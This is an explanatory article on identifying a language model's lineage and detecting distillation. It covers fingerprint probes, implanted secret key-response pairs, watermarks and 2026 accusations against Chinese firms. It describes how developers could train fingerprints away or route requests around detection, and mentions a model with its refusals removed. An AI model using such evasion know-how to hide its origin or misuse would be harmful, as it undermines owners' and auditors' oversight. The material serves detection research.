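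Resellers of proprietary models don't have the weights, so either the developer would have to sign its answers or the reseller would have to prove that it forwards requests and replies unchanged. Wu and colleagues point out that a signature protects only what it covers. If the developer signs the answer but not the token count, a reseller can still overcharge, and even a signed count isn't proof that the count is correct. The ordinary APIs of the 20 resellers they tested offered no such proof, so the researchers had to rely on comparing answers, token counts and charges.

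## How fine-tuning changes a fingerprint

A developer who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights by fine-tuning, merging or quantising it. The new model usually still resembles the original, which helps a lineage test link the two but makes it harder to identify which one is behind an API.

### Why one distance threshold can't do both

Suppose a method measures the distance between two models' answers. A light fine-tune is 0.1 from its parent, an unrelated model is 0.4 away, and a heavy fine-tune is 0.5 away. An observer who wants to identify only the parent itself should accept endpoints closer than 0.1. Finding all of the parent's descendants would require a threshold above 0.5, which would also include the unrelated model. A lineage test may therefore have to measure something that further training is less likely to change.

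LLMmap's training makes it particularly unsuitable for tracing a model's lineage. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on 42 models, six of which are derivatives of others in the set. Smaug, for example, is derived from Llama-3-70B. The training treats each derivative as a separate model, so it pushes the derivative's signature away from its parent's, just as it does with two unrelated models.

Hu and colleagues tested whether LLMmap could trace fine-tuned models to their originals, using a database of five original models. It matched 79% of Llama-3-8B's fine-tuned derivatives to Llama-3-8B, but also wrongly matched 8% of unrelated fine-tunes to it. With quantised models, it matched 33% of the derivatives and 56% of the unrelated models. The test was hard for LLMmap because its questions are designed for chat models, and this Llama-3-8B is a pretrained model that has not been tuned to follow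 instructions.

### Five derivatives of one Llama model

Pasquini and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moves a signature. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five derivatives by other developers: one for medicine (UltraMedical), one for using tools, one for logic puzzles, one trained on a general-purpose dataset, and an "abliterated" version, whose developer had removed its refusals. They averaged each model's signature over 25 serving settings and computed its cosine distance from the original's.

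The abliterated model stayed closest to the original. It answered harmful requests, but its other answers hardly changed. For example, when a system prompt told both models to act as a fitness assistant, both claimed their training data consisted of user interactions.

The fingerprint changed most in UltraMedical, the medical fine-tune that named OpenAI as its developer. It still refused to explain how to build a bomb, but in different words. The original model's reply was a brief refusal with an offer of other help, while UltraMedical's reply emphasized that such instructions would be inappropriate and illegal.

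Pasquini and colleagues conclude that broad training, which changes the answers to all kinds of questions, affects a fingerprint more than training with a narrow target. The subject of the training data is a poor guide to how broad the effect will be. The medical model moved farther than the one trained on general data, even though medicine is a narrow subject. This is probably because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so training on examples with a different tone and structure from its usual answers can change its tone and structure everywhere. Removing refusals, by contrast, requires changing only one kind of answer.

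The distances also depend on which questions are asked. Only one of LLMmap's eight questions is a harmful request, while two ask who made the model or which model it is. If most of the questions had been harmful requests, the abliterated model might well have been farthest away.

### Finding probes that survive further training

Hu and colleagues' own method, LLMPrint, which they presented in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), searches for probes whose answers survive further training. The owner needs full access to the original model but only API access to the suspect. Each probe makes the original choose between two words, such as "cat" and "dog". It starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", followed by 20 adjustable tokens. The search repeatedly replaces these tokens to minimise

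−log σ(z₊ − z₋) + α |z₊ − z₋| + β max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z₊).

Here z₊ and z₋ are the raw scores of the two words as the first token of the answer, the sum covers every other token, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). Hu and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 1.

The first term favours one of the two words, and the second keeps its lead small. Together they make the probe specific to the original model, because an unrelated model could easily score either word higher when the original scores them almost equally. The third term penalises prompts on which other tokens score close to the pair. This makes the probe more robust, because further training shifts all the scores and could move a close third token ahead of both words.

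A near-tie may seem a strange choice for a test that has to survive further training. Chauvin and colleagues used near-ties for the opposite purpose, to detect tiny changes in a model's weights. But LLMPrint uses 300 probes, and a derivative doesn't have to preserve every preference. It only has to agree with the original more often than unrelated models do. Hu and colleagues measured this agreement for 13 unrelated models and set the threshold at

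τ = μ + 1.64s,

where μ is their average agreement and s its standard deviation. If unrelated models agreed with the original on 55% of probes on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, the threshold would be about 62%. About 5% of unrelated models would exceed it if agreement followed a normal distribution.

Hu and colleagues tested 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised derivatives of five models, choosing popular ones from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each original model, they used the derivatives of the other four as the unrelated models. The table gives the results when the suspect's API returned only text.

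| Original model | Fine-tuned derivatives detected | Unrelated fine-tunes flagged | Quantised derivatives detected | Unrelated quantised models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.4% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 89.3% | 0% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 96.1% | 0% | 88.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 86.7% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |

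LLMPrint also detected 64 of 70 models that other developers had made by merging Llama-3-8B with something else. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the missed fine-tunes to damage from training. The missed derivatives of Mistral lost about 22 percentage points on whichever of three benchmarks showed the largest drop. Missed derivatives of the other four original models lost only about 6 to 9 points on average, so damage is a weaker explanation for those misses.

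Each check takes 30,000 requests, because the owner must sample every probe 100 times to see which word the suspect prefers. Doubling the number of samples raised the false positive rate for Llama-3-8B to 9.3%. The method also depends on secrecy. A developer who knew the probes and word pairs could train the preferences away and escape detection completely. A developer who knew the method and its settings but not the word pairs could still reduce detection to 17%. When the developer knew only the general idea, LLMPrint still detected 97% of the models it had caught before.

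### Setting a baseline from unrelated models

Random prompts can also reveal that one model descends from another, if the owner knows how often unrelated models agree on them. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short prompts to the suspect, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and compare only the next token. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". The test reports descent only if the suspect matches the possible parent on a significantly larger share of prompts than it matches any single control.

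Each comparison with a control adds another chance of error, so the test uses stricter thresholds for the smaller p-values. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 10, the next 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

For example, if the suspect matches its possible parent on 40% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 32%, the p-value for that comparison is about 0.0001. If the figures are 34% and 32%, the p-value is about 0.17, which is too high for a positive result. With 10,000 prompts, the same two-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.001, which may be low enough for a positive result, even though such a small gap could easily have a cause other than descent.

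In experiments on a collection that included 383 derivatives with under a billion parameters each, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall (the share of derivatives that the test matched to their parents) from 56% to 77%. But precision (the share of positive verdicts that were right) fell from 95% to 92%, because the test also detected more similarities that didn't come from descent. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90% across this collection and another of larger models.

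The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used four random controls instead of all 57 in the small-model collection, precision fell below 10%. Two unrelated coding models may resemble each other more than either resembles a general chatbot, so the controls for a coding model need to include other coding models. But if a control is itself an undisclosed descendant of the possible parent, it raises the baseline and hides real descent.

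### Shared training data and shared mistakes

Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data can also cause false positives, and a developer accused of copying could raise this objection to any test of overall similarity. The best way to answer it would be to compare the suspect with a control model trained on the same data as the suspect. If the suspect were still much closer to its possible parent than to the control, shared data would be a poor explanation. But an outsider often can't find out what data the suspect's developer used.

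Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common origin than shared correct answers, because good models tend to agree on correct answers anyway. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma: Induced Decision Regions Reveal LLM Provenance* (not the similarly named work by Krishna and Jain), look for multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong. They take 3,000 exam questions and present each one with its four options in four different orders. They keep a question if the original picks the same wrong option in more than half of the orders and an unrelated model picks it in fewer than half. From these, they choose the 40 questions on which the original prefers its wrong answer most strongly and the unrelated model gives it least often, since strong preferences should survive further training better than near-ties. The suspect model answers each of the 40 questions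 in all four orders, and its score is the share of those 160 answers that match the original's.

Selecting the questions greatly increases the contrast between related and unrelated models. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its instruction-tuned version on 32 and with Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model from the same company, on 21. On 40 selected questions, it agreed with its instruction-tuned version on 39 and with Qwen3-1.7B on 10, which is about how many matches random guessing among four options would give.

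In a larger test with 770 pairs of models, the method had an AUC of 0.967. It detected 87.8% of related pairs while flagging at most 1% of unrelated ones. The test used seven original models and their derivatives. Three of these seven groups were Qwen models with similar designs and training methods, and pairs from different Qwen groups made up 96 of the 672 unrelated pairs. The 1% limit allows at most six false matches, so even if all six were among those 96, the error rate on them would be about 6%. This is fairly good evidence that similar training alone rarely produces a match.

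This doesn't fully answer the objection. Comparison with one unrelated model can filter out common mistakes, but not a mistake that two developers' models learned from the same obscure source. A suspect model could also have learned the mistakes by training on the original's answers (distillation) rather than by inheriting its weights.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin also retested LLMmap, LLMPrint and Nikolić and colleagues' test. When they queried pretrained originals with plain text but most of the suspects in a chat format, all three did slightly worse than guessing, with AUCs between 0.43 and 0.48. When they used plain text for every model, including instruction-tuned originals, Nikolić and colleagues' test reached an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.965 for the method that uses mistakes. Mismatched prompt formats can hide a similarity that survives further training, so an owner should use the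 same format for the original and the suspect where possible.

LLMPrint reached only 0.625 even with matching formats. To save computing time, the retest used 100 probes instead of 300 and a fifth as many search steps. The shorter search alone probably doesn't explain the poor result, because Hu and colleagues still detected 91% of Llama-3-8B's fine-tuned derivatives with that reduced number of steps. LLMPrint may therefore be less reliable in general than its original results suggest.

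### Fingerprints implanted before release

All these methods rely on behavior a model already has, so an owner can apply them to a model that is already public. Before release, an owner can instead train the model to give secret responses to secret prompts, called keys. A match is then unlikely to come from shared training data, because the owner chose the responses at random and nobody else's data should contain them.

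Keys made of random tokens are easy for a company hosting a copy to recognise and block. Ordinary English keys are harder to spot, but pairing them with random responses requires large changes to the model, and its performance drops significantly after about 256 pairs. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore choose responses that are plausible but uncommon. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. If a key ended with "I start the day with a cup of", they might skip "coffee" and "tea" and choose "cocoa".

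Training also repeatedly pulls the weights back towards their original values and mixes in text that the original model wrote. With both safeguards, Nasery and colleagues implanted 24,576 keys in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its average benchmark score. They then fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Of 8,192 implanted keys, more than 60% still worked. The next table shows the trade-off with 1,024 keys.

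| Responses | Safeguards in training | Average benchmark score | Keys that survived fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

With the better responses, the safeguards improve the benchmark score by about three points but cost the owner a fifth of the keys.

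Extra keys can make up for those that fine-tuning erases. If the owner tests M keys, chooses each response from k tokens and requires more than m matches, the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is at most

exp[ −(2/M)(m − M/k)² ].

With 100 keys and k = 3, requiring more than 60 matches keeps this chance below one in a million. If so many keys have disappeared that the owner can require only 40 matches, the upper limit on this chance is 41%, too high to be useful as evidence. With 1,000 keys, requiring the same proportion, 400 matches, lowers the limit to about 0.014%.

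Owners have other reasons to implant thousands of keys. Each test may reveal a key, which the host can then block. An owner who licenses the model to several companies can also trace leaks by giving each copy a different set of keys. Companies that compare their copies could detect keys that only one of them has, so Nasery and colleagues put each key in a random 24% of copies. In simulations where three companies cooperated, a pool of more than 2,048 keys, or about 500 per copy, was almost always enough to identify at least one of them.

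A more recent method puts the mark in all of a model's answers on one subject, so there are no special keys to block. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, train a model to end its answers about mathematics or medical diagnosis with sentences that follow private patterns. A pattern specifies how the ideas in a sentence, such as a calculation and its result, relate, but not the exact words. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new questions on the subject and counts the answers whose endings match a pattern.

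Some conclusions will match by chance. From unmarked models, Sun, Chen and colleagues estimated that this happens in at most 2.95% of answers. To keep the false positive rate for a whole model below 0.1%, they set the threshold at

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5,

which they rounded up to 22. The method detected the mark in all 57 combinations of marked model and test condition, including quantisation and further fine-tuning. It flagged none of the unmarked models, although the main comparison included only three. A model trained on similar medical writing might use the same patterns more often than those controls did. But it would have to use them in about 22% of its answers, more than seven times the estimated limit, before a false match became likely.

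## Detecting that a model was distilled from another

A lineage test cannot detect that a model was distilled from a rival's if the two have separate weights. The teacher's owner has to show instead that the student's behaviour changed in a way best explained by this teacher's answers.

### Why resemblance is weak evidence

Two models can write alike, or give the same false name, because they learned from the same web pages. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested how well resemblance identifies a teacher. They trained small student models on maths answers from three known teachers and compared each student's answers with those of four candidate teachers. Comparing embeddings identified the right teacher for all seven students of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but for only one of six students of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and none of six students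 of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

Models distilled from Llama may have been easier to detect because Llama has a distinctive format. In one sample, all 200 of its answers used numbered "Step" headings. But a developer can keep a distilled model from learning such habits by asking the teacher for a different format, and can also make a model that never saw Llama's answers use the same headings.

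Rawat and colleagues also measured the probability each student assigned to each candidate teacher's text. The most probable text came from the right teacher for only two of the 19 students, fewer than random guessing would get on average. Some text is easy for almost any model to predict, so a high probability may have little to do with the student's training.

### Comparing the student with an earlier version

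Rawat and colleagues propose correcting for this with a reference model, usually an earlier version of the student. Their method measures how much better the student predicts the teacher's text than the reference model does.

The loss of a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that a model gives its tokens, so a lower loss means that the model predicts the text better. If ℓ_R is the loss of a candidate's answer under the reference and ℓ_S its loss under the student, the candidate's score for that question is

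f = ℓ_R − ℓ_S.

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, with these average losses:

| Whose text | Loss under the earlier version | Loss under the student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

Raw likelihood points to B as the teacher, because the student's average loss is lower on B's tokens (0.70) than on A's (0.80). The reference score, which compares the student with its earlier version, points to A. The typical probability the student gives A's tokens rose from 33% in the earlier version to about 45% (e^−0.80). For B's tokens, it rose only from 49% to 50%, so the student probably learned little from B.

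To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students, one for each combination of four small base models, three teachers and two sets of maths questions. They kept the 19 that did better than their base models on two maths benchmarks. They tested each student with questions from the set it had not trained on, and added a fourth candidate teacher, Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of them. The reference score identified the right teacher for all 19, even when the test questions were about programming. In a separate experiment with one small Qwen model, 32 training examples were enough for the right teacher to rank first.

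The method also worked on seven published models whose developers had disclosed training them on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It ranked R1 first among ten candidates for all seven, even though Rawat and colleagues didn't know exactly which prompts and filters the developers had used.

These results depend partly on the investigator being able to measure the probability that one model assigns to text another model wrote. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but commercial APIs usually give probabilities only for text that their own model generates, if they give them at all.

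The reference also has to resemble the student. For students based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and distilled from GPT-OSS-120B, two instruction-tuned references always led to the right teacher, while two untuned references never did.

Unusual instructions to the teacher also make the method less reliable. When the teacher wrote its answers under a special maths template that the investigator didn't know, the method succeeded for only two of four students. Showing the candidates a few of each student's answers, so that they would imitate its style, raised this to three.

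The most serious limitation is that the method failed for all seven published models when Rawat and colleagues gave it only R1's final answers, without the long reasoning that the models had also learned from. OpenAI and Anthropic hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so an outsider who suspects that a developer distilled one of those models has to work with this weaker evidence.

### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

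One candidate always has the highest score, even if the student had no teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin δ, the difference between the two highest average scores. They accept the leading candidate only if δ is significantly larger than a threshold τ, using

t = (δ − τ) ÷ (s/√N),

where N is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two candidates' scores across questions.

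In the example above, δ is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. With 200 questions, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.067, t is about 6. A value that large would almost never occur by chance if the true margin were at or below the threshold. The threshold is above zero because a test against zero would also accept trivial margins. Rawat and colleagues also correct for having picked the best of several candidates, and they require two separate sets of questions to point to the same teacher.

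This yes-or-no test is weaker than the identification test. It detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 whose teachers were reasoning models but only one of Llama's seven. To check for false positives, Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list of candidates and checked whether the test flagged another model. It flagged none when they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but it wrongly flagged a candidate for five of the 19 students when they used only students of different teachers.

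The second figure is probably more relevant to a real dispute, because an investigator may not know of any students of the teacher. A single threshold also worked poorly on published models. A value of 0.067 gave the right verdict in 65 of 76 laboratory cases but only 15 of 28 cases with published models, which is close to chance. After Rawat and colleagues recalculated the threshold from other students of R1, the full test detected six of the seven published models and produced no false positives.

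Every model in these tests had a teacher, even when that teacher was missing from the list. The results therefore don't show how often the test would wrongly flag a model that had no teacher.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer.

The most convincing result concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Its preview version from November 2024 served as the reference. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, ranked first with both sets of questions, well ahead of the next candidate. GPT-OSS-120B was also a candidate, but it came out months after QwQ-32B and can't have been its teacher. R1's lead over it suggests that QwQ-32B moved towards R1 in particular and not just towards reasoning text in general. DeepSeek's licence allows others to distil R1, so doing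 so would not be misconduct.

For DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older than R1, so many differences between the two have nothing to do with distillation.

A second test relies on o1 and o3 using characters outside the basic English set unusually often. Rawat and colleagues replaced each such character in o1's text with a numerical code and measured how much this raised a model's loss on the text, relative to the reference. This relative loss rose by 0.057 to 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's answers, by at most 0.037 for models that had probably never trained on those answers, and by 0.937 for R1.

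R1's figure is nearly 13 times that of any known student of o1. R1 may have trained on far more of o1's text than those students did, but the poor reference could also have inflated the figure. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same measure was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B, so the choice of reference alone can more than double it.

The results for GPT-OSS are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI has published no close predecessor to serve as the reference model, so the test used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers and o1 ranked low, although o1 seems a more natural teacher because it is also OpenAI's model. Rawat and colleagues point out that o1's hidden reasoning lowers its score. If GPT-OSS did learn from o1, the method ranked the wrong models highest.

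The paper describes all three results as preliminary. The method assumes that a model has at most one teacher, but developers may use several, and some candidate teachers may have been distilled from one another. It is also unclear which model the method would identify as the teacher if one wrote the training text and another rewrote it. One of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

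### Training guilty and innocent models for comparison

Before accusing a particular developer, owners need to know how often a model that wasn't distilled from theirs would look equally suspicious. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026), a short preliminary study, estimates this with shadow models, which the auditor trains for comparison. The auditor trains half on the teacher's reasoning and half on the reference answers in a public dataset, keeping everything else about the training the same.

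For each question, the auditor measures how probable every shadow model finds the teacher's reasoning. This gives one bell curve for the distilled models and another for the independent ones. The evidence from question i is

λᵢ = log [ p(suspect's value | distilled) ÷ p(suspect's value | independent) ],

and the total Λ is the sum over all questions.

Suppose that, on one question, the distilled models have an average log-probability of −0.9 per token and the independent ones −1.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A suspect model that averages −0.95 has λ = (0.15² − 0.05²) ÷ (2 × 0.2²) = 0.25. This favours distillation by a factor of only about 1.3, but hundreds of such questions can add up to strong evidence.

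The auditor converts the total to a p-value by ranking the suspect among the M independent models:

p = (1 + number of independent models with a total at least as high) ÷ (M + 1).

Chen and Du used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher, Llama-3.2-3B as the base for the other models, 500 questions, and 50 shadow models each for the distilled and independent groups. Single questions barely separated the two groups, with an AUC of 0.67, but the totals separated them perfectly. The test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. It also flagged suspects trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, although their totals fell in the gap between the two groups.

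With 50 independent models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 of them, which would be very expensive for a large model. For the test to work, the suspect's developer must also have trained it in much the same way as the auditor trained the shadow models.

The experiment also lacked suspects trained on a different teacher's reasoning. Such a model might assign higher probability to all reasoning text, including text from a teacher it never trained on. An accused developer could raise this objection, and answering it would require a third group of shadow models trained on other teachers' reasoning.

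Chen and Du assume that the teacher's owner has logged the questions the suspect's developer asked, and they use those questions in the test. This would connect the logs, which are evidence that the developer received certain answers, with a measurement of whether the model learned from them. These two kinds of evidence usually remain separate.

### Marks that a student inherits

A teacher's owner can make detection easier by marking the teacher's answers. These marks are in the text itself, and a student picks them up by learning from it. They differ from the secret keys and responses that an owner implants in a model to recognise copies of it.

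A common watermarking scheme uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a new green list and red list at every step. The teacher's software slightly raises the scores of green tokens, and a student that trains on enough of the resulting text learns to favour them too. Only someone with the key can check for this preference.

Raising every green token equally wastes some of the effect on words that hardly fit. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small proxy model to estimate which changes a student would learn best. If the proxy gives token t a probability of qₜ and all the green tokens together a probability of G, the teacher's score for t changes in proportion to

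qₜ(1 − G) if t is green, and −qₜG if t is red.

Suppose the proxy gives a red token a probability of 0.6 and two green tokens 0.3 and 0.1, so that G is 0.4. The changes are −0.24 for the red token and +0.18 and +0.06 for the green ones. A green token with a probability of 0.001 would hardly change.

To test a suspect, the owner has it predict the next token after n different pieces of text and calculates the average share g of green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green each time, the chance that an innocent model would have a share at least this high is at most

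exp[ −2n(g − 0.5)² ].

With a green share of 52%, this limit is 45% for 1,000 pieces of text but only 0.03% for 10,000.

In a test on school maths problems, the owner could see only the suspect's text and had used a different model as the proxy. Xu and colleagues detected 55 of 100 students without flagging any of 100 unmarked ones. The plain green-list scheme detected 24, with about the same loss of quality. With only 100 unmarked models tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

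The teacher solved 67% of the problems with this mark, compared with about 80% with a weaker one. Few providers would accept such a large loss of quality for all their customers, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking only answers to suspicious accounts. But a developer who also collects answers through unsuspected accounts would then have a mix of marked and unmarked text, and detection weakens as the marked share falls.

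Other watermarks avoid this drawback by leaving the teacher's probabilities unchanged. When several words would do, such as "overcast" and "grey", a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. A watermarked model instead computes this number from a secret key and the preceding words, so someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the numbers it produces.

A student inherits only a faint trace of such a watermark. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for it indirectly:

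1. They collect the suspect's answers to 1,900 questions. They also generate answers from the teacher under its real key and 999 decoy keys.
2. For each set of answers, they calculate how a small model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. This gives a direction in the space of possible weights.
3. They remove the directions that unmarked models share, such as those that come from the subject or the format.
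4. They measure how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches that of each key, and rank the real key among the decoys.

The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000. If the suspect never trained on marked text, its answers don't depend on which key the teacher used, so the real key is equally likely to have any rank.

Chang and colleagues at Meta tested 1,200 students built on 24 models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An earlier method that counts favoured tokens detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases.

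The next table shows what affects detection in the harder case of three preceding tokens, at a false positive rate of 1%. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains instead of the whole model, and its rank determines its size.

| What varies | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the teacher's answers | 99% at temperature 1 | 51% at temperature 0.5 |
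| Marked share of the training text | Over 90% when three quarters is marked | About 1% when a tenth is marked |
| Subject of the owner's questions | 83% for maths like the training data | 4% for programming, 1% for general chat |
| Size of the student's adapter | 100% at rank 512 | 16% at rank 16 |
| Later training of the student | 93–100% after reinforcement learning | 1% after fine-tuning on other reasoning text |

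A detection rate of 1% is no better than chance. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the student wasn't distilled from the teacher, especially if the teacher's owner doesn't know which subjects the student's developer was interested in. Rewriting the teacher's answers before training also weakens the signal in the student's text. But when Chang and colleagues had the fine-tuned students' weights and training text, an existing test still detected 95% of the students in the last row of the table. A court that could order a company to hand over both might learn much more than an outsider with API access.

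A positive result shows that the student trained on text with the owner's mark, but not how its developer got that text. The developer may have bought it, or someone else may have published it. A few marked web pages in a large collection would probably not trigger the test, given the results when a tenth of the training text was marked. But those students trained on 1,900 examples, so they are only a rough guide to models that train on billions of pages.

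Claude's answers now carry a watermark of this kind. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, introduced to comply with the EU's AI Act, not to catch distillation. Chang and colleagues also tested SynthID, again with three preceding tokens, and detected 78% of students at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Anthropic might therefore be able to detect its watermark in future rival models. But it warns that the watermark may be unreliable on six older Claude models, including Opus 4.6, if the user changes the temperature or similar settings.

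### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has made the most detailed public accusations of distillation, in a February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, and a September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*.

| Accused company | Exchanges in the February post | Claims in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
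| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Resold access to Claude through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |

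Nearly all the evidence Anthropic describes comes from accounts and traffic. In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to individual researchers through request metadata. Data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior employees. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

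OpenAI has made a similar accusation. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

If these records are accurate, they are good evidence that the companies obtained Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms, but weaker evidence of what the companies did with them. The contents of some requests help show this. Anthropic reports that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, so Anthropic may have seen the training itself. It says only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training process. It states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows which models received the data.

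Neither document reports a test of the accused companies' models. Anthropic is in a good position to run one, because it has Claude's full reasoning, which outsiders lack, and Alibaba has published the weights of some Qwen models. Anthropic could compare two successive versions with the method of Rawat and colleagues and publish the scores. The watermark wouldn't help with the campaigns in the table, because they took place before Anthropic introduced it in August.

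A behavioural test could also miss some of the alleged uses. According to the February post, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a model that learns from grades doesn't have to imitate Claude's writing. Zhipu allegedly used Claude to evaluate answers from another American company's model. A model trained on those answers might resemble that company's model more than Claude.

Outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the accused companies and used the February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the post, but that isn't evidence for or against the claims.

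The accusations also raise the question of when distillation is wrong. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as alleging violations of "corporate law" and asked where industry standard practice begins. In its post, Anthropic cites only its terms of service and regional restrictions, and calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". Anthropic objects to the lack of permission and the use of fake accounts, neither of which would leave a trace in a student's answers.

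### Kimi requests answered by Claude

The September report also accuses Moonshot of substitution, which is different from distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded customers' requests for its Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It then saved at least some of the exchanges as training data, so the same request could involve both substitution and distillation.

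Anthropic's evidence is again traffic to its servers, which received requests containing the customers' own material, including internal code and passwords from several Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows that customers saw Claude's replies. Longer conversations could show this, because a new request usually includes the earlier messages, so it would contain both Claude's reply and the customer's reaction to it. Anthropic does distinguish between companies here, as it found no indication that Xiaomi, which sent saved conversations to Claude, used the replies to serve customers.

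Customers could in principle have checked Moonshot's service themselves, using the verification tests for APIs. The number of queries needed would have depended on the share of requests that Moonshot diverted, which Anthropic doesn't give. The relayed requests came to about 30,000 a day, which would be 1% if Moonshot handled three million a day. At that share, even if half of Claude's answers were of a kind that Kimi almost never gives, a customer would have needed about 600 queries for a 95% chance of seeing such an answer.

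DeepSeek's alleged relay would have been harder to find. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for signs of certain coding tools, such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and forwarded only some of the requests that had them. An auditor who sent ordinary test questions would have reached a real DeepSeek model every time. To detect the relay, the auditor would have had to send the questions through one of those tools.
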